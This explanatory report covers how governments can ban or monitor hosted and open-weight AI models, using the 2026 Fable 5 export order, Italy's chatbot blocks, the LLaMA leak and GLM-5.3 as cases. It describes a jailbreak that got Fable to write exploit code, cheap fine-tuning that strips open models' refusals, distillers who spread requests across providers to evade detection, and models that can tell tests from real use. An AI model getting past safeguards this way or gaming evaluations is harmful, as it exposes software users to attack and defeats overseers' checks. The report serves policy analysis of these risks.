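# Banning, identifying and monitoring AI models after release

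## How AI models are released and what a ban or a monitor can reach

An AI model is a computer program that learned its behaviour from data. Companies release models in two main ways. Some keep the model on servers and sell access over the internet, and others publish it as a file that anyone can download. A government may later want to ban the model, find out who is running it, or learn how it affects society. How well it can do this depends largely on who holds a copy, because only those people and firms can obey an order or answer a question about the model.

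### Weights

The models behind today's chatbots and coding assistants are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, adds up the results and puts the total through a fixed function. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly to reduce the model's mistakes. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research by more than 100 experts, the first stage of training a leading model occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The report puts the cost of developing such a model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

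Training an AI model produces a file of weights. Qwen3-235B, which the Chinese company Alibaba published in July 2025, has 235 billion weights, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. At two bytes each, they take up 470 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The software to run such a file is free and widely available, so anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can question, copy and alter the model without the developer's knowledge. Everyone else has to send their questions to somebody who holds the weights.

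A hosted model's weights stay on servers the provider controls. People use the model over the internet through a website or app, and other software sends it requests through an application programming interface (API). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Between the two, some providers let customers adjust a hosted model without giving them the weights, and some published models have licences that restrict their use. "Open source" is a stricter label than "open-weight". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the information about training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires.

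### From developer to user

Suppose a bank builds a customer chatbot on a hosted model. The developer that trained the model holds the weights. It knows what data went into training and how the model performed in internal tests, and it keeps much of this private. It can change or withdraw the model for all of the developer's customers at once.

The host runs the model on its servers. The host is often the developer, but it may be a cloud provider. Every question and answer passes through the host's machines, so the host can filter them, look for signs of misuse and close a customer's account. But the host's customer is the bank, so the host cannot tell the bank's account holders apart unless the bank passes on more information. It also cannot see what anyone did with the answers.

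The bank is the deployer. It writes the chatbot's standing instructions, connects it to account data and may add its own filters. Bengio and colleagues call the result a system, to distinguish it from the model inside. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content checks. The bank knows its customers and hears their complaints. It can switch off the chatbot or replace the model, but it cannot inspect the weights. The user sees a chat window and may not know which model is answering.

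A hosted model can thus be shut off centrally, as happened with two Anthropic models in June 2026. This possibility also worries customers. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), an essay in favour of open weights, attributes European governments' interest in them to a fear of depending on foreign models that they cannot inspect and that a vendor can withdraw at will.

If the bank chooses an open-weight model, it can still rent access from a company that hosts the model. Epoch AI's data list DeepSeek-V3.2 twice, once as served by DeepSeek, its Chinese developer, and once as served by Fireworks, an American company that runs other firms' models. If the bank uses Fireworks, its questions go to Fireworks and not to DeepSeek, and its service would continue even if DeepSeek closed its own. Fireworks could cut the bank off, but the bank could switch to another host with the same weights.

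The bank can instead download the file and run it on its own machines, as can any of its customers with good enough hardware. The developer and host are then no longer involved, so nobody outside sees the questions, and only the person at the machine can turn the model off. No data goes to any company, which *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) counts among the advantages of such models for physicists. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it or recall copies already downloaded.

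*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) warns that running an open-weight model locally can take substantial computing power and expertise. Mozilla's figures suggest that smaller machines are limited to weaker models. On a common index of model quality, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the leader, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored twenty-three points below. Narrow tasks need far less computing power. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal.

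That example also supports leaving open weights unrestricted. They let people adapt a model to a minority language, keep medical or legal records in-house, and test a model for flaws without asking its maker. But people can also adapt these models to cause harm, which is an argument for restricting them. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

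### Altered models and imitations

Fine-tuning is further training that changes an existing model's behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images. Someone else might fine-tune a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which can take very little data. Developers have tried to make open-weight models "unlearn" harmful knowledge before release, but according to the 2025 update, researchers have undone this with fewer than 100 training examples.

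A derivative model is made from an existing model by fine-tuning it, merging its weights with another model's, or compressing them to fit a smaller machine. It may have a new name and behave quite differently, even though most of its knowledge still comes from the original.

Distillation does not require access to a model's weights. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a strong "teacher" model, and the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which about 1,000 examples from leading models were enough to fine-tune a highly capable student. Because it needs a teacher, distillation alone cannot surpass the best existing models, but it can spread their abilities, including those of hosted models whose weights were never released.

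### What a ban can forbid

"Banning a model" can mean forbidding any of six acts, and each falls on different people.

| Forbidden act | Who has to comply | What the ban leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers, and firms that rent them computing power | Models that already exist |
| Publishing | Developers, and websites that distribute weights | Copies that people downloaded earlier |
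| Hosting | Cloud companies and others that run models for customers | Copies on private machines |
| Selling | Vendors of access, and of products with the model inside | Free copies and in-house use |
| Importing | Firms that bring in foreign weights, services or products | Domestic models, and foreign ones already in the country |
| Using | Every business and person under the law | In theory nothing; in practice, use that no one detects |

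Users of a hosted model depend on the provider for every answer, so an order to stop hosting it also ends its sale and use. With an open-weight model, a government can ban hosting while people keep using the model on office servers, or ban use but have no way of seeing it. A ban on one named model also leaves unclear whether it covers a fine-tuned version under another name or a student model trained on its outputs. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

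### What a monitor can ask, and why earlier tests cannot answer

Monitoring a model after release can mean tracking which model is running where, what people use it for, and what effects that use has. In the bank's case, the host could report that its model serves the bank, and the bank could report that customers mostly ask about mortgages, but neither might know whether those customers end up with worse loans. When a copy runs on a private computer, even finding out which model is running there depends on the owner's cooperation.

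Developers usually test a model before they release it, but the results are not a substitute for monitoring it afterwards. A test cannot show where the model will run or what its use will lead to. It might predict how the model will behave in use, but there are several reasons to doubt even that.

Testers often examine a model by itself, but the public uses it as part of a larger system. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for testing AI abilities, points out that deployed systems have their own instructions and tools, and sometimes call on other AI systems, so results for the model alone do not represent how the whole system will perform. Most safety work still focuses on the model. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems, cites a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and 3% target the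 full system.

Models that score well on tests can also behave badly. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models were fine-tuned to sound warm and empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. In a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong benchmark scores still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. Some models can now distinguish a test from real use, which makes good test results harder to trust. Users also use models in ways that no tester thought of. For reasons like these, *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that auditing should continue while a system is in use.

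Early testing is still useful. It is the developer's last chance to withhold the weights of an open-weight model, and a careful developer can use it to try some of the abuses that might follow release. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned versions of them for harmful purposes and reported that these versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. That is useful evidence, but only about the kinds of tampering OpenAI tried, using the methods of 2025.

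### Hosted and open-weight models in late 2026

The best hosted models are still months ahead of the best open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a public hosted model first reached an open-weight model's score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's hosted Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The top open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a score that a hosted model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026.

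The gap varies with the task. For cyberattack and cyberdefence skills, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The particle physicists' *Blueprint* cites a rule of thumb of six months to a year and calls open models less useful for theoretical work. A model that is behind can still do harm. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which the open-weight GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. If the lag holds, an ability that worries a government in a public hosted model today will probably be available for download within a year, and perhaps by spring.

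Hosted models have a far larger known audience than open-weight models. ChatGPT alone has about 1.2 billion weekly users (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). But among businesses and programmers, open-weight models have a substantial share of usage on some services, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). In the data company Databricks's enterprise index, their share rose from 7.3% of tokens in July 2026 to 30.9% in November (Blake, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*). On a gateway run by the software company Vercel, it was 56% in August (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). Each share describes one company's traffic, and customers of such gateways shop around for models, so neither represents the whole market.

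All these numbers come from companies that handle models' traffic, so they exclude a copy running on a bank's own server. Surveys can pick up some of that use. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers said they used open models and 71% closed ones, with half using both. But surveys depend on what developers choose to report, and they don't show which model is running on which machine.

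## Banning a model that runs on a company's servers

A government can ban a hosted model by ordering a single company, its provider, to switch it off. A request from a customer's software typically includes the name of a model and a key that identifies the customer's account. The server checks whether that account may use that model, and if not, it returns an error or sends the request to a different model. To switch the model off for everyone, the provider only has to make the server refuse every account access to it. If cloud companies also offer the model to their own customers, they have to cut off access as well.

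Switching a model off for only some people is harder than switching it off for everyone, because the provider has to know who they are. A ban may depend on a user's location, employer or nationality, and an ordinary customer account may record none of these. A foreign provider may also ignore the order. The government must then ask domestic firms to act, such as internet companies that can block the website and app stores that can remove the app.

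### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made Fable generally available with strong safeguards and gave Mythos, which had fewer, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block what looks like hacking.

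Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording prompts that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of this, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience.

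The order targeted foreigners, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Within hours, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, American and foreign. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote on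 X that officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and computing power for testing them.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's

The official reason, given in Lutnick's letter, was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave a fuller account. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that made Fable usable as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the fault or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents his account alongside Anthropic's. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a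 House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

The case for ordering a shutdown by letter is mostly about speed. If a model can help attackers break into software, they gain more working attacks each day it stays online. Nobody can take those attacks back, but officials can lift a shutdown as soon as they find that they were wrong. New regulations normally require public notice and comment, which takes far too long in such an emergency, whereas a letter to one company binds it immediately. Anthropic had also kept Mythos from wide release because of its hacking ability. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes a security researcher who thought the company had itself supplied the government's justification.

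Anthropic disputed the facts, saying that the flaws Fable found were minor and that several weaker models found the same ones. It said every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If that is right, the shutdown took almost no capability away from attackers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that no provider can yet prevent every jailbreak, so withdrawing models over one narrow bypass as a rule would halt new releases across the industry.

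Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It says governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. This order came in a private letter that did not explain the security concern in detail. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

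The two sides were already in conflict. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills, which suggests that risk was not the only reason for the decision. The public evidence on the technical question favors Anthropic. The company ran the comparison itself, but it named the models and reported the results, while officials described the danger in general terms.

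### Is using a hosted model an export?

American export controls also apply to some transfers inside the United States. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country counts as an export. Lawyers call this a "deemed export", and the law treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a company in California shows controlled chip designs to a French engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to France.

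The rule therefore depends on what counts as a release. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.15* (2016), technology or source code is released when inspecting an item reveals it to a foreign person, or when someone shares it with them in speech or writing. An Anthropic engineer's handling of the model's weights probably counts as a release, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* A customer in Toronto who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights, which stay on the provider's servers.

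The department's past opinions favour the view that such a customer receives no export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that renting out computing power over the internet was a service outside the regulations, because the provider sent the user no software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), the bureau extended this to programs that customers use in the cloud without downloading them. It found no export of software but said there might be an export of technology.

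The government could argue in two ways that a model is different. One argument relies on distillation. If a foreign laboratory can acquire some of a model's abilities by asking it enough questions, then giving the laboratory access might amount to handing over the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code, which a computer runs, to the source code that a programmer wrote. Yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. If the possibility of this laborious extraction does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every chat a release.

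Rozenshtein suggests the other argument, that the model's answers could themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. Instructions for building such a tool could qualify, whether a person or a model wrote them. This argument supports restricting dangerous answers, but it would justify cutting off all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, which the two sides disputed.

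Even if access counts as an export, the order was unusually broad. It relied on two provisions. One deals with military intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the department used it to require a licence for every foreign person, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that provision before.

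No court has settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) by Spencer Fane, its law firm. The Remote Access Security Act would give the department clearer authority. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not voted on it as of 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). Its sponsors mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries. The think tank IAPS expects in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the bill could also affect how the department treats remote use of AI models.

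In November the department issued a regulation to restrict China's remote access to advanced computing power (Kurland 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*). But renting chips is a different service from querying a finished model, and authority to regulate chip rental does not automatically extend to queries. The *Harvard Law Review* essay makes the stronger case that ordinary use of a chatbot was not an export under the regulations as they stood in June.

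### Italy's blocks on ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy has acted against two foreign chatbots under privacy law. On 31 March 2023 its data protection authority announced that it had ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by closing ChatGPT to users there, then reopened it about four weeks later after changing its privacy notices and adding an age check.

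In January 2025 the authority issued a similar order against DeepSeek. The Chinese companies operating the service had replied that they did not do business in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. The regulator had much less leverage over a company that denied its jurisdiction. The order covered only DeepSeek's own service and its handling of personal data, not the published weights of its main models.

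OpenAI had an easier task than Anthropic would have in 2026, because OpenAI had to sort users by location. A website can estimate a visitor's country from their internet address and refuse the connection. Visitors can get around this block with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a computer in another country, or with Tor, a free network that relays traffic through several computers to hide its origin.

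*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) measured how Italy's ChatGPT ban affected programmers' output. It used hourly data on more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. It compared the change in Italy after the ban with the change elsewhere over the same days. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced all the countries alike, such as a shared holiday. Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered.

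Kreitmeir and Raschky used daily data on Google searches and Tor use to find out whether people were getting round the block. They compared Italy after the ban with a "synthetic" Italy, a weighted mixture of other countries that had matched it before the ban. Use of tools for bypassing censorship rose significantly in Italy relative to this mixture. Output may have recovered because programmers soon found a way back to ChatGPT, but they may also have got used to working without it. There were no daily figures on actual VPN use, and searching for a VPN shows only interest in one.

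Later work makes the 50% look uncertain. *Beyond Code* (2025) examined the same ban and found an immediate 8.7% fall in productivity. It notes that the true fall may be larger, because programmers who evaded the block are counted as people without ChatGPT. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found that less experienced programmers at first produced more and better code during the ban, perhaps because ChatGPT had been distracting them. The output of whole projects, however, fell. The studies agree more about evasion than about how much work was lost. They also describe the chatbots of 2023. Programmers now hand whole tasks to AI agents, so a sudden block could disrupt more of their work.

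### Checking who the customer is

To exclude some users and keep the rest, a provider has to check identities. The usual checks establish different things, and each has gaps.

| What the provider checks | What it can learn | Whom it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Roughly where the connection comes from | Foreign nationals inside the country, and people using a VPN |
| Payment card or phone number | The country that issued it | People who borrow or buy someone else's account |
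| Passport or identity card | The account holder's nationality | Other people who later use the account |
| Company registration | Which organisation is paying | Its foreign staff, and the users of its products |

The order in June did not count permanent residents of the United States as foreign, so a provider would have needed to see a French customer's residence papers as well as a passport. Asking hundreds of millions of people for such documents would take time and money, and would turn away honest users who lack them or do not want to hand them over. The provider would also hold identity records that thieves might want.

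Business customers would have to do their own checks, because the provider cannot see who uses the products they build on its model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to trace every tool that might call the two models, including coding software and automated agents that call them in the background. Some products switch to the newest model automatically, so a company could have been using Fable without choosing it. Greenberg Traurig also told clients to find out which foreign employees and contractors could reach the models, directly or through another system.

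The arrangement of 26 June avoided most of this work by approving organisations instead of individuals. A provider can carefully check a short list of companies and agencies and leave them to manage their own staff. That suits a specialised product such as Mythos 5. For a public chatbot, it would exclude almost everyone, and whoever writes the list would decide which businesses get the best tools.

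Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, objects more broadly that controls on access turn private companies into gatekeepers, which must judge users and their intentions while also trying to sell to them. The companies know their systems better than any regulator does, but their commercial interests can conflict with the public's.

### Companies that got in anyway

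Identity checks are less effective when users lie. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory about companies that had answered such checks dishonestly. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* reports that the agencies said six Chinese firms (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) had been distilling American models without authorisation since 2024, in breach of the providers' terms of use.

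The firms had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of exchanges. They spread their requests across the developers' own services, cloud companies and resellers so that no single provider saw the whole pattern. MiniMax moved its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's launch, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

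Fable 5 was among the models the agencies listed. They said Moonshot had used Fable 5's answers to train Kimi K3, and a later Kimi model led Raschka's open-weight ranking in December. A Chinese company had thus gained useful access to the model that the June order was supposed to keep from Chinese military intelligence. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but SecureWorld points out that they gave no direct evidence that it directed them.

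The agencies asked American providers to share information about suspicious accounts and to limit how fast customers can send requests. They also recommended giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, since a warning would prompt them to switch accounts. But honest customers, such as large businesses and laboratories running benchmarks, also send huge numbers of requests. If a provider mistakes one of them for a distiller, that customer may get poor answers and never learn why.

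### Whom a ban stops

A complete shutdown is much harder to evade than a ban on selected users, because false accounts and resellers are useless once the provider stops serving the model. The June order shows how quickly a shutdown can work when the provider obeys. It also gave the government leverage, and Anthropic added a safeguard and made new commitments in less than three weeks. A government can therefore respond more effectively to a sudden, serious danger in a hosted model than to one in a model whose weights are already on private computers.

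But a complete shutdown also takes the model away from hospitals, software firms and the people defending networks, so pressure to restore access builds fast. Rival models, meanwhile, stay available. William Reinsch, a former head of American export controls, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls push buyers towards foreign alternatives and encourage other countries to develop them. But Reinsch accepts that loose controls let the technology reach adversaries, and considers neither approach clearly better.

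A selective ban is easier to tolerate over a long period. It reliably excludes ordinary users and companies that follow the law, and it makes access slower and more expensive for others. It is least effective against a well-funded organisation willing to lie about its identity. Neither kind of ban can recover the answers such an organisation has already collected, or switch off a model it has trained on them.

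## Why published weights cannot be recalled

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, it cannot be shut down centrally. To get rid of it, a government would have to find every copy and make each owner delete theirs. Nobody keeps a list of the copies, and many soon differ from the files the developer published.

### Downloads and the LLaMA leak

Developers usually publish weights on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. If a government orders the site to remove a model, people can no longer download it there, but those who already have the files keep them. They can upload the files to another site, such as China's ModelScope, which may ignore an American order. They can also share them through BitTorrent, which splits a file into pieces that users send directly to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Officials would have to find everyone sharing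 the file, in every country, and anyone they missed who had a complete copy could start sharing it again.

Meta had this problem in 2023 with LLaMA, a set of four language models. On 24 February it offered the models to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later someone on the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that users soon put the weights on Hugging Face and GitHub, and that Meta filed takedown requests. The security news site CyberScoop reported that several torrents offered the model, and that someone had asked to add a link to one of them to Meta's GitHub page.

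One of the requests was Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, which accused a GitHub repository called llama-dl of hosting LLaMA or helping people download it. Meta's agent stated that all or most of the repository's forks, linked copies made by other users, also infringed, so GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories. One letter to a cooperative website can take down hundreds of pages, but this one had no effect on the torrents. In June, two US senators complained to Meta's chief executive that the leak had made the model "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

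Meta had advantages that a government would usually lack. It sent the notice less than three weeks after the leak, and it could claim that every copy infringed its rights. A developer that publishes weights on purpose normally gives the public permission to copy them, so a government would need some other legal ground for removal. The government would probably also act much later, after many people had changed their copies.

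### Altered copies

Many users start by compressing the model. Someone whose machine is too small to run Qwen3-235B can round each 16-bit weight to one of 16 values, which takes only four bits to store and shrinks the file from 470 gigabytes to about 118. The compressed model may answer slightly worse, but for most purposes it is the same model. Other users round to different sizes and save in different formats, so officials would have to look for many files for each banned original.

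Fine-tuned versions are harder to define. Some people publish the complete altered model, which officials could in principle treat like any other copy. Others publish an adapter, a small file of changes that users apply to their own copy of the original. An adapter contains none of the original weights and does nothing without them, so lawmakers would have to decide whether sharing one is an offence.

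People also merge models, for example by averaging the weights of two models with the same design. If a government has banned only one of the two, it has to decide how much of a banned model a lawful one may contain. People can post any of these versions online under a new name without mentioning its origin, so a search for the banned name would miss it.

Finally, companies put models into products, so a copy may be in a phone app, a customer-service program or a piece of factory equipment without the buyer knowing. Officials would have to identify the product and get its maker to replace the model in an update. Customers who never install the update would keep the banned model, as would anyone with an old backup.

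### The spread of Qwen

Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of open-weight models. Alibaba claims that its roughly 460 published models have been downloaded more than 3 billion times and have led to over 300,000 derivative models (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face's count is lower, at 2.045 billion downloads in 2026 up to August and 151,448 derivatives, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. Part of the difference probably comes from other download sites, as Hugging Face's figures exclude ModelScope, according to the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT. CCPIT also describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total, while Fortune reports it as the total for six months.

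Neither number measures how many copies exist, because a company's servers may download the same model many times and a person who downloads it once can make any number of copies. The number of derivatives is a better guide to what officials would face. Even on Hugging Face's lower count, there are more than 300 for each model that Alibaba published. Users added 180 to 210 a day during the first seven months of 2026, according to Hugging Face figures quoted by Constellation Research. At that rate, about 6,000 more would appear if officials spent a month drafting a ban on the whole family. Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed models and versions ready for fine-tuning, is the third-largest source of derivatives on the site, after Qwen and Google.

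Hugging Face's spring report (2026) counted more than 2 million public models. The top 200 accounted for 49.6% of all downloads, while about half of the models had fewer than 200 downloads each. Removing the best-known versions of a model would therefore quickly inconvenience most of its users, but it would do much less to stop a determined criminal, who needs only one obscure copy.

### What a file hash can find

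A website can recognise an exact copy of a banned file by its hash, a short string of characters that a fixed procedure calculates from the file's contents. SHA-256, a common procedure, produces 64 characters for a file of any size. Identical files always have the same hash. Two different files almost never share one, because there are 2<sup>256</sup> possible hashes, or about 10<sup>77</sup>. A government could send websites a list of banned files' hashes to check each upload against. Renaming a file would not get it past the check, because the hash depends only on the contents.

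SHA-256 is designed so that even the smallest change to a file produces a completely different hash. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Someone who slightly changes one of Qwen3-235B's 235 billion weights therefore gets a file with an unrelated hash, although no user could tell the two models apart.

Developers often split a large model into dozens of files, each with its own hash. Changing one weight changes only one file's hash, so the other files still match a list of the original hashes. Compressing the model, merging it with another or fine-tuning it throughout changes every hash. To recognise such a copy, an investigator has to compare the weights or test how the model answers. A website can check only the files people upload to it, so a list of hashes has no effect on copies kept on private computers.

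### Removing the safeguards

Zhipu, a Chinese company known abroad as Z.ai, announced its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026 with several layers of safeguards. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that the company had systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Zhipu can require all of these safeguards on its own servers, but once the weights are public, it cannot make anyone else run the screening and monitoring systems.

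The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safety training is the only safeguard contained in the weights, and that people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, notes that this takes little money or expertise. It also reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of model versions with their safeguards deliberately removed, including hundreds based on OpenAI's gpt-oss, so most people who want an unrestricted model do not have to remove the safeguards themselves.

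Some safeguards are weak even before anyone alters the weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's protections between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated attacks. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and has a commercial interest in the comparison. But AISI, which sells no models, also found that the safeguards on the earlier GLM-5.2 and on DeepSeek V4-Pro hardly interfered with its tests of hacking ability.

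Researchers are trying to make published models harder to misuse. One approach is "unlearning", which is easily reversed. Another is to alter how a model represents a dangerous concept internally, but people with the skill to fine-tune models can often undo that too. Bengio and colleagues report evidence that filtering harmful material out of the training data protects open-weight models more robustly than the other methods do. If a model never learned something, there is no hidden knowledge for a small amount of fine-tuning to bring back.

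Filtering seems to work better against complicated abilities, such as helping to develop a weapon, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Developers also cannot be sure of catching every harmful document in the vast collections used to train leading models. The material that makes a model good at programming also helps it attack software, so removing all of it would make the model much less useful. Bengio and colleagues still considered the protections for open-weight models immature in November 2025.

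GLM-5.3 also shows that filtering the data for the first stage of training is not enough. According to Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from later training. Its hacking skills grew faster during that training than the company had expected. Filtering the original data could not have prevented this difference between the two models. To avoid releasing a model with these added skills, Zhipu would also have had to control the later training, or test the result and decide not to publish it.

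### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

How long a dangerous ability stays out of public hands depends partly on how soon open-weight developers can reproduce it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, was the first AI model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help, according to Fasano and colleagues. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they would have a head start before similar models became generally available. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

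At first there was reason to think the head start might be long. Epoch AI placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, so other developers had an unusually large advance to match. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out on June 16, but it was well short of Mythos Preview.

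AISI compared GLM-5.2 with older hosted models. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months AISI measured for most of 2025, but AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would match Mythos Preview's recent jump.

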